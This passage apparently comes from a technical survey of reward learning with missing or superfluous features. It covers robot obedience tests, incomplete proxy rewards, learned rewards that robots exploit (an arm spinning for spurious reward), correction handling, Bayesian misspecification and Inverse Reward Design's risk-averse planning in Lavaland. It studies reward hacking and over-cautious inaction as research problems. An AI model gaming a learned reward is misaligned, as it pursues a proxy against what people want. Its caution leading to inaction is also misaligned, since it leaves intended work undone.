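Milli and colleagues tested robots with the wrong features by simulating a human who cares about ten features and chooses among ten actions in each round. They drew the human's weights and the features of every action from a standard normal distribution. They set the noise parameter to 2, which is $\beta = 0.5$ in the notation used here. The maximum-likelihood robot considered either some of the ten features or all ten plus some irrelevant ones.

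A robot with too few features obeyed less often than it should have, and its advantage could be negative, meaning that blind obedience would have been better. A robot with too many features obeyed more often than one with exactly the right features, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues concluded that a designer who is unsure which features matter should give the robot too many rather than too few.

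Geometry explains much of this. If we plot the ten actions as points, with one axis per feature, an action can be best under some candidate only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all ten. With one feature, the points lie on a line, and only the two at the ends are corners. With two features, about 5.5 of the ten are corners on average, and with nine or more, all ten are. A robot that considers only one feature can therefore follow just two of the ten possible first orders, while one that considers nine or more will follow any of them.

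In later rounds, extra features make it easier to find weights under which every order so far was the best choice, including the mistaken ones, so the robot trusts the human for longer. The true reward is still among the robot's candidates, because the robot can give the irrelevant features a weight of zero, and further orders move its estimate towards that reward.

A robot with too few features never collects all the attainable reward. Its long-run loss can be calculated in this setup because the features are independent. The robot eventually learns the right relative weights for the features it has, and the missing features of the actions it picks average out to zero. It collects about 95% of the attainable reward with nine of the ten features, 69% with five and 41% with two. Following every order would yield about 70%, so autonomy still helps if one feature is missing but not if half are.

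### Ten rounds of obedience as a test

Milli and colleagues used the theorem about first orders to design a test for missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds. For each of the ten orders, it fits the weights to that order alone, as if it were the first, and checks whether it would have obeyed. A robot with the right features should almost always pass this check. If the robot fails too often, it probably lacks features, so it keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when none were.

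The test works only if the robot has many actions to choose from. With ten actions, a robot that lacks one of the ten features passes every time, though it loses little by going undetected. With three actions per round, a robot that has only two of the ten features would also pass, because the actions are then three points in a plane, which normally form a triangle with every point at a corner. The test also requires the robot to act on the maximum-likelihood estimate, since a robot that acts on the posterior mean may disobey a first order merely because of its prior. Later robots apply a related check to physical corrections they cannot explain.

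### What optimisation does to an omitted variable

In these simulations, the robot ignores a missing feature but doesn't push it in any particular direction. A more powerful optimiser may push it. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge, the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". One of those variables may be something people care about.

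The word "often" matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold if the system maximises a variable and so drives it to unusual values, but a system that only has to keep its variables at plausible values might behave differently. (As the title indicates, the post nevertheless counts some objectives of a gentler kind as dangerous.)

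Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving an attribute out of the reward does harm. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot maximises a proxy reward that increases with some attributes and omits at least one. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were not, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

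Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the other two at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. If the system shifts resources evenly, the total rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. Early results would therefore make the proxy look good.

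Here the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that any incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off than any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

1. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

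The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. It fails if, for example, someone cares only about the total in two bank accounts. A robot ordered to fill one account can then overdraw the other without doing any harm.

Under these conditions, one missing attribute out of a thousand is enough. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, a robot that lacked one feature out of ten lost only about 5% of the attainable reward. The main difference is that their robot picks from ten random actions, where more of one feature doesn't mean less of another. Adding features steadily reduces the harm there, but if the robot can trade every omitted attribute for one that counts, a longer list may not help much until it is complete.

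Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for remedies that do not require a complete list. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to do without knowing what the omitted attributes are. Alternatively, people can keep revising a short list so that it includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the robot works slowly enough for people to react and does not waste resources. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot keeps the others fixed.

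### When extra features do harm

The advice to err on the side of more features comes from simulations in which the rounds are independent, the extra features are unrelated to the relevant ones and the human is noisily rational. One recent experiment outside that setting is consistent with it. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), one agent has to infer the reward of another agent that it is trying to influence. The score was −131.8 with two superfluous features added to the inferred reward and −130.9 with five, both better than a baseline that exerted no influence.

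In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) obtained a much worse result. They trained neural networks to predict which of two recorded attempts at a task a simulated judge would prefer, then trained robots to maximise the learned reward. In one task, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses, but the network also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speed of each joint. After 52,326 comparisons, it correctly predicted 96.6% of the judge's preferences in new pairs. Yet the robot folded its arm and spun, and it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward.

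In the recordings, faster joints went with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The robot then spun faster than in any of the recordings and collected a large learned reward for it. Performance fell almost linearly as the network received more irrelevant features.

In Milli and colleagues' simulations, neither half of this failure can occur. The extra features vary independently of the relevant ones, so further orders soon correct a wrong weight. The rounds are also independent, so the robot can't seek out situations where a wrong weight raises its estimated reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much the second point matters. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then spends about 100 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it averages about 1 per step. If the learned reward wrongly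 gives 5 per step for being at a waypoint, the agent will collect more learned reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

Tien and colleagues also tested missing features, using a robot that feeds a patient. When the reward network had information about the food, the robot succeeded in 97% of attempts. Without that information, it succeeded in 4%, because it spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the patient's mouth. A robot that also could not observe the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%, so the failures came from the learned reward. The results for missing and superfluous features come from different tasks, so they do not show which error is worse in general.

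The two errors call for different remedies. More data can correct a superfluous feature, but only if the data separate it from the relevant ones, and cannot correct a missing feature if nothing else in the space can stand in for it. *CIVIL* (2025) notes that a misleading correlation in a robot's observations persists however many demonstrations people give. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), no model learned from corrections to a robot's path near a laptop and a cup that only the laptop mattered. One of the models did learn this from examples in which someone moved the laptop away.

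Another remedy is to keep the extra features but discourage the learner from using them. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm how to deliver a mug, with 19 numbers describing the scene. They used a language model to predict from the person's instruction which numbers were relevant, then penalised the learned reward for depending on the others. Without the penalty, the learner needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably. Deleting those other numbers instead worked poorly, probably because the language model sometimes labelled a relevant one irrelevant. This supports a weaker form of Milli and colleagues' advice, which is to leave doubtful features in the space but require more evidence before the learner gives them weight.

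The robot's assumptions about the human matter too. If a maximum-likelihood robot only misjudges how noisy the orders are, it behaves exactly as it would have with the right noise level, because the error rescales all the weights and leaves their ranking of actions unchanged. But a systematic bias in the orders can change what the robot does. If someone tends to order whatever comes first on the menu, a robot with a feature for menu position will learn that the person values position and keep serving the first item. When a person's behaviour fits a slightly wrong reward, the robot learns that reward, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that no number of demonstrations removes the error.

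How large such errors can become depends on the kind of bias. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small bias can cause an enormous error in the inferred weights if an adversary tailors it to the observed actions. They also found a condition that rules this out. Roughly, once raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

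$$\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the person's behaviour departs from the model and $c$ measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes between nearby weights. The value of $c$ depends on the direction in which behaviour is least informative. Adding a feature can therefore lower $c$ but never raise it, and a feature that closely tracks another can bring it near zero. With a biased human, each extra feature can only weaken this guarantee.

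## A robot arm pushed by hand: when no candidate reward is right

A person pushes away a robot arm carrying a cup because it has come too close to them. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. The push also lowers the arm slightly, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use this example to show how a value learner can reach a false conclusion when none of its candidate rewards explains the evidence.

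The robot follows the path with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a push bends the planned path $\xi$ into $\xi'$. If $\Phi$ lists the total of each feature along a path and $\theta$ the penalty per unit, the standard rule for updating the penalties is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,[\Phi(\xi') - \Phi(\xi)],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A push that reduces the arm's total distance from the table therefore raises the penalty for being far from the table, whatever the person had in mind.

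### Discounting an inefficient push

Someone who wanted the cup nearer the table would push the arm straight down. A mostly sideways push is a wasteful way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. Bobu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure that is fast enough to run while the arm is moving:

1. The robot calculates how much the push $u$ changes each feature it knows.
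2. It finds the weakest push $u^*$ that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It estimates how rational the person looks, given the features it knows, as
$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)},$$
where $k$ is the number of components a push has.
4. It converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that the push concerned a known feature. To calibrate this step, the researchers recorded pushes by people whom they had told what to correct.
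5. It applies the standard rule but multiplies the step by $p$.

Suppose a push has two components, down and sideways, and only the downward one changes the distance from the table. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives $\hat\beta = 4$, while one of 3 down and 4 sideways gives about 0.06. Both lower the arm equally, so the standard rule responds to them equally, but the new rule barely responds to the second.

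Bobu and colleagues first tried the estimate on recorded data. Twelve people pushed a seven-jointed arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated what $\hat\beta$ would have been if the robot had known only some of these features. It was close to zero when people were correcting an unknown feature and significantly higher when they were correcting a known one (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so the standard rule would have learned from those pushes.

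In the main study, 12 participants corrected the robot in four tasks and tried both rules without knowing which was which. The robot had the relevant feature in two of the tasks. When it lacked the feature, the new rule led to significantly better paths than the standard one (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), so the caution did no measurable harm. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, as one would expect of a method that only keeps the robot from learning the wrong things. The study was small, and the researchers told participants which path to teach.

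The robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* responds to a similar warning sign in the opposite way, by continuing to obey when it suspects that it lacks features. In the 2020 journal version, Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. That would be a poor response to someone trying to keep the arm away from their body. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask, which avoids both learning something false and continuing on the unwanted path.

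### Why more features make the gap harder to see

The journal version extends the method to full demonstrations. The robot doesn't need to update its belief quickly in this case, so it can keep a joint belief over 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. All the weight vectors have length one, because doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ leaves every prediction unchanged. Without that restriction, a robot that could not explain a person's behaviour might conclude that they cared very little about anything.

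Twelve people guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature, its belief stayed spread over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

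The method was less successful when the person started in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because others had ignored the laptop. The check can also raise a false alarm. People who wanted the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the best path under the robot's feature drops to the table at once, so single demonstrations looked erratic. The method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

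Bobu and colleagues warn that the check becomes less reliable in more expressive spaces, where some candidate may fit almost any input. As a rough illustration, suppose a push has seven components and each known feature responds to a different one. A push in a random direction has, on average, a seventh of its squared strength in each component. A robot that knows one feature would then find six sevenths of the push wasted on average, one that knows five would find two sevenths wasted, and one that knows all seven would never find any wasted. Testing each feature separately, as Bobu and colleagues do for pushes, reduces this problem, but a longer list of features still makes it more likely that one fits by accident. Milli and colleagues advise including too many features, which makes a robot more willing to follow orders, but the extra features also make it harder to notice that the one that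 matters is missing.

### Asking for the missing feature

A robot that notices it is missing a feature can try to learn it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for *feature traces* when $\hat\beta$ is low. To teach it to avoid a laptop, a person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. A small neural network then learns a function that falls steadily along each trace, from about 1 to about 0. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of training data. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain to update the weight.

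The alternative was to learn a reward directly from demonstrations, using the 27 coordinates of the robot's joints and the objects around it. This much broader space can represent the missing feature without anyone naming it. But in three tasks, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones with any amount of data. They also improved with more data, while those learned from demonstrations showed no such trend. Twelve users, most with technical backgrounds, also taught features in a simulator. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. However, the researchers had told the users which features to teach, and people may find it hard to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the idea by having people teach every feature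 separately before they teach the reward.

A push is an ambiguous way to show a robot what its candidate rewards leave out. As *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* points out, pushing an arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. If the person instead moves the laptop and the robot repeats the same motion, only the laptop can explain the change.

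Language can be more direct. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a language model to propose missing features one at a time. Prompting a model for features worked less well overall and tended to produce many irrelevant ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore also lets the model remove or generalise features. If a user says not to spill coffee on the laptop, the robot adds a feature for the laptop, widens it to cover all electronic devices and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best), this method scored 0.99 in a test that required all three kinds of edit, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features and 0.83 for one that could only delete them from a long list. Over five successive corrections, the comparison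 methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. The language model relies on common sense, though, so it may misjudge unusual personal preferences. Conversational assistants can extend their lists of possible goals in a similar way.

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations provide too little information about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own $\beta_i$, which measures how much care the demonstrator took over it. Since behaviour depends on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, someone who forgot about the laptop behaves the same as someone who considers it unimportant. Their robot looks for features whose values vary a lot between demonstrations, names them and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses a similar diagnosis to choose pairs of paths for the person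 to compare. Merker and colleagues want the list of features to be short, because people have limited patience for questions and each added feature doubles the number of possible sets of neglected features.

### Certain of the wrong candidate

It may seem that a learner without the right candidate would at least remain uncertain. Usually it doesn't. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 70% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. If 50 of 100 tosses come up heads, a learner that began with even odds ends up with odds of

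$$\left(\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.8}\right)^{50} \approx 800{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of 70%. Chance matters at this stage, and in about one run in ten the learner still favours 20% after 100 tosses. After 1,000 tosses this almost never happens.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* explains which candidate wins. If $P$ is the true distribution of observations and $Q$ is the distribution under a candidate, it is

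$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This is how much less log-probability the candidate gives each observation than the true distribution does, on average. It is 0.087 for the 70% hypothesis and 0.223 for the 20% one. The difference of 0.136 adds up with every toss, so the odds in favor of the 70% hypothesis grow exponentially.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended it to much larger spaces. If several candidates are equally close, the posterior may never settle. When a fair coin is tossed and the hypotheses are 30% and 70% heads, each head multiplies the odds for 70%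 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3. Ten more heads than tails, which is not unusual in 100 tosses, gives odds of about 4,800 to 1, and a later run of tails can reverse them. Learning is further complicated for a robot because its actions affect which corrections it receives. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such learners, whose actions do not always converge.

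For a value learner, the "closest" candidate is the one that best predicts behaviour, and that candidate may be a bad guide to what the person wants. Suppose the owner in the rug example walks round the rug only because a cat sleeps beside it, and the robot considers only $w=0$ and $w=5$. With $\beta=0.5$, each detour multiplies the odds for $w=5$ by about 8, so after ten walks the robot puts the odds that the owner minds about the rug at about a billion to one. If the cat moves to the longer route, the robot will disturb it to avoid the rug.

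### How Bayesian comparison penalises breadth

A designer who can't decide between a narrow space and a broad one could use Bayesian model comparison, which scores each space by the probability of the data averaged over that space's prior. A broad space usually contains a candidate that fits at least as well as any in a narrow one, but it also contains many that fit badly and lower the average. The *Occam factor* measures this loss as the ratio of the average fit to the best fit.

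One hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A broader space treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and includes the fair coin. If 50 of 100 tosses come up heads, the broad space's best candidate fits as well as the narrow hypothesis, but its Occam factor is about 1/8, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the narrow hypothesis. With 60 heads the odds are almost even, and with 65 they are 11 to 1 in favour of the broad space.

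This penalty applies only when the data contradict the extra candidates. Suppose one designer lets the rug penalty $w$ range from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1,000, both with uniform priors. If the owner crosses the rug once, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the narrower range, because almost all the values in the wider range make crossing very unlikely. If the owner walks around the rug, the odds are 1.3 to 1 in favour of the wider range. So designers can't rely on model comparison to remove extreme candidates, because people seldom do the things that would be evidence against those candidates.

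The penalty can also fail altogether when the model is wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted standard regression models, which assume equal noise in every observation, to data with varying noise. As the data accumulated, the posterior shifted to models with more and more variables. A reward learner with a single $\beta$ similarly assumes that people are equally careful at all times, which they are not. It might therefore acquire spurious features in the same way, although the experiments did not test this.

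### When the truth is in the space and the learner still misses it

Making the space so broad that it can't exclude the truth works if the data have a finite number of possible outcomes, like tosses of a coin or a die. A Bayesian whose prior does not exclude the truth will then eventually find it. The same holds for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that this approach can fail for a die with infinitely many sides. Freedman had constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution but leads the posterior to converge on a different one.

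Critics could dismiss that prior as contrived, so Diaconis and Freedman also analysed one that a practising statistician had proposed. The statistician wants to estimate a fixed quantity from measurements with random errors that are symmetric around zero, but doesn't know the error distribution and puts a very broad prior on it. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate settles near a wrong value, too high about half the time and too low the other half. The mean or median of the measurements would have given the right answer.

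A value learner with a flexible model of human error faces a similar problem, because it also has to separate a fixed quantity from deviations of unknown form. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about explanations that no data can distinguish. But in Diaconis and Freedman's example, the Bayesian with the broad prior fails to find the answer, although a simple method can find it from the same data.

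How the prior spreads belief over a large space can matter more than the size of the space. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, considered an outcome that may depend on any number of yes-or-no features. Their prior is a mixture of models that use only the first feature, the first two and so on without limit. Even with unlimited features, the learner finds the truth, whatever it is, if each model has a normal prior, which makes very large effects improbable, but it usually fails if the priors are flat. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) summarises later results that guarantee success under similar conditions, which usually limit the prior probability of the most complex parts of the space.

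### Enlarging, checking and tempering

Statisticians who suspect that a model is wrong can enlarge it, check it or let it learn more slowly. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) reviews all three responses and notes that more data generally won't solve the problem.

Of these options, only *enlarging* the model can give a reward learner the right answer when its hypothesis space excludes that answer. The learner then has to reinterpret its old evidence. Suppose the robot that watched ten detours adds the hypothesis that the owner minds only about the cat, with a penalty of 8. The same ten walks now favour the rug hypothesis over the cat hypothesis by just 2 to 1. The earlier odds of a billion to one were correct, but only when the alternative was an owner who minded about neither. A robot that had kept its conclusions and discarded the observations could not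 make this revision. Jewson adds that a richer model should not sacrifice too much structure or become too slow to compute, and that even very complex models can be misspecified.

*Checking* means comparing the favoured candidate's predictions with the data, as well as comparing the candidate with its rivals. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time produces 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses about once in 45,000 runs, so a learner that checked would reject the hypothesis it was almost certain of. The estimate $\hat\beta$ serves as a similar check for pushes. But a check can't detect a wrong hypothesis that predicts the data well. An owner who minded about the rug would take ten detours in a row 62% of the time, so those walks give no sign that the learner's hypotheses leave out the cat. Statisticians also run sensitivity analyses, varying the assumptions to see whether the conclusions change.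 A robot could vary its list of features or its value of $\beta$ in the same way and, if its choice of action changed, ask the person.

*Tempering* raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, which is usually below 1:

$$P_\eta(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)^{\eta}\,P(r).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the 100 coin tosses typically give odds of about 4 to 1 for the 70% hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses the odds are back at 800,000 to 1, so a fixed learning rate only delays false certainty. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, learns the rate from the data and tends to choose a small one when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. They found its results on their regression problem encouraging.

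Tempering also keeps a reward learner from overreacting to a single mistake. Suppose the rug is an heirloom ($w=50$) and its distracted owner walks across it once. Under the noisily rational model with $\beta=0.5$, this slip divides the odds of $w=50$ against $w=0$ by about $6\times10^{20}$, and no realistic number of later detours could make up for it. With $\eta=0.1$, the slip divides the odds by only 120. Statisticians often handle such outliers by changing the model instead. If the robot assumes that people act at random 1% of the time, the slip divides the odds by about 175, and the robot can still learn from ordinary behaviour at full speed.

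A single learning rate discounts informative pushes as heavily as misleading ones. Bobu and colleagues' method adjusts the discount for each push. If $p=0$, it leaves the weights unchanged, as a learning rate of zero would. With either method, discounting evidence makes the learner rely on its prior for longer, so a poorly chosen prior does more harm.

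## Lavaland: a wide posterior combined with risk aversion

A robot can represent the right feature and still have no evidence about its weight. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep to dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward function for these three kinds of terrain and tests it on a training map that contains no others. The robot is then deployed on a map with lava, which the written reward does not penalise. If the robot takes that reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

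The proposed remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Designers settle on a reward function because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it reveals little about other situations. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $w$ a candidate for the intended weights. The model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(w')}\,dw',$$

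where $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ lists how much of each feature a robot following $\tilde w$ would pick up, on average, on the training map. The designer is thus a noisily rational human whose options are reward functions, and each option is as good as the behaviour it leads to in training.

The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ is hard to compute because the integral covers every reward function the designer could have written, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one to find $\tilde\phi$. The robot can't leave the constant out, because it differs between candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of reward functions. The other integrates over the robot's possible routes, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what the written reward leads to on the training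 map and treats the result as $\beta$ demonstrations by the designer.

No route on the training map touches lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever weights the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$, and the posterior over it is as wide as the prior. For example, two candidates that give lava −10 and +10 but agree about everything else keep their prior odds.

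### Why uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out

Suppose a short cut saves 2 points but crosses three lava cells, and the weight of lava, $\ell$, is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10. Compared with the long route, the short cut gains $2+3\ell$, which is +2 on average and −28 at worst. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut, despite a 47% chance that this is the worse route. It behaves just like the literal robot, because only the mean of $\ell$ affects its choice and that mean is zero. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the long route because the short cut could lose 28 points.

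Risk aversion also fails without a wide posterior. If every candidate reward function gave lava a weight of zero, the worst case of crossing would be +2, and even the most cautious robot would cross.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined a wide posterior with risk aversion. Their robot samples candidate reward functions from its posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Theorists disagree about whether agents in general should maximise the worst-case reward or the average.

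### Four versions of the experiment

The researchers measured how often the robot touched lava, which made up 5% of the test map. In two versions, the robot had simple indicators of terrain:

- *Side effects.* The robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the training map has no lava.
- *Reward hacking.* Two sensors each report the terrain and always agree in training. On the test map, lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Training can't show how much of a target's value belongs to each sensor's report, so the candidates disagree about these cells. They agree about a cell that both sensors call a target, and the cautious robot goes there.

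In both versions, the cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one, and the researchers judged that it avoided the problem reliably.

The other two versions have no lava feature. Each cell produces 50 noisy numbers, whose distribution depends on the terrain.

- *Raw observations.* The designer takes 1,000 sample readings from grass, dirt and targets and fits a linear reward to them. The results were almost as good as with the simple indicators. Many different weightings of the 50 numbers lead to the same behaviour on familiar terrain but value lava differently, so the robot can tell that its reward there is uncertain without having any concept of lava.
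- *Classifier.* The designer trains a classifier to label every cell as grass, dirt or target and rewards the labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier has to give lava one of the three labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell a target. The labels are also a non-linear function of the readings, so a linear reward struggles to reproduce the behaviour that the designer intended.

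Having many candidate reward functions doesn't help if they all have the wrong form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward function would come close to the true one.

### Worst case per step or per route

The robot can look for the worst candidate for a whole route or for each step separately:

$$\max_\xi \min_w \; w\cdot\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{s\in\xi} \min_w \; w\cdot\phi(s).$$

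The two rules agree about the three lava cells, since the same candidate is the worst for all of them. They differ if a route crosses one lava cell and one ice cell, and one candidate gives these −10 and +10 while the other gives +10 and −10. The route's total is zero under both candidates, but the per-step rule scores it as −20, which neither candidate gives.

The per-step rule was nevertheless substantially more robust in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the robot has only a sample of candidates. Suppose it draws 100 candidates and meets three unfamiliar terrains with independent weights. The chance that at least one candidate has all three weights in their worst tenth is about 10%. But each weight will almost certainly be in its worst tenth in at least one candidate, which is enough for the per-step rule.

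Worst-case estimates for each step also add up along a route, so a long, safe detour can look dangerous. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which the agent is unsure about the probability of crashing rather than the reward. An ordinary cell has a worst-case crash probability of 0.0019, but over the 25 cells of a detour this comes to 0.046. The agent prefers the detour to a hazard only if it has visited those cells often enough.

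### Compared with what?

Adding a constant to every feature doesn't change which action has the highest expected reward, but it can change which action has the best worst case. In the example, the long route counted as zero. If the short cut counts as zero instead, the long route is worth $-2-3\ell$, which is −32 at worst, and the robot crosses the lava under the same cautious rule. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the designer has to choose a baseline.

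Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. If the baseline is the average feature totals from training, the robot tries to reproduce those totals. The third baseline adjusts for how much reward each candidate reward function makes available across the map. The training baseline worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

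Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret. Because regret compares policies under the same candidate, it doesn't depend on the zero point. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), this rule led to much lower true regret than the worst-case rule. But under this rule the robot would cross the lava, because crossing could turn out up to 28 points worse than going round, while going round could turn out up to 32 points worse than crossing.

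### How caution turns into inaction

A robot that avoids everything uncertain will avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Each untested feature the designer adds to the space gives the robot one more thing to avoid.

Suppose each untested feature appears independently in 5% of cells. With one such feature, 95% of cells are clear and the robot can walk around the rest. With eleven, only 57% are clear. On a large square grid, clear cells stop forming a connected path across the map once their share falls below about 59%, so the robot has to cross something untested or give up. If staying put has zero reward, the robot will move only if the target is worth more than the worst-case loss on the way. A wider range of possible reward magnitudes makes that loss larger.

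The candidates' probabilities matter much less. They don't affect a true minimum, so a candidate with a probability of one in a thousand can rule out a route as effectively as a likely one. With sampling, that candidate can rule out a route only if it is drawn, which happens about 10% of the time in a sample of 100 and almost always in a sample of 10,000. The sample size therefore partly determines how cautious the robot is.

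Simulated agents do get stuck this way. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent could reach its goal by a short, risky path or a long, safe one. It took neither, because it explored so cautiously that it kept overestimating the cost of the long path.

Milder risk-averse rules also lower expected return. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested a planner that maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100. With a slow but accurate method of computing the posterior, this planner scored about 4 points lower in expected return than one that used the posterior mean, and about 2 points higher in the worst tenth. With the paper's faster approximation, it scored about 17 points lower in expected return and less than 1 point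 higher in the worst tenth. Both gains in the worst tenth were within the margin of error.

### Asking the designer

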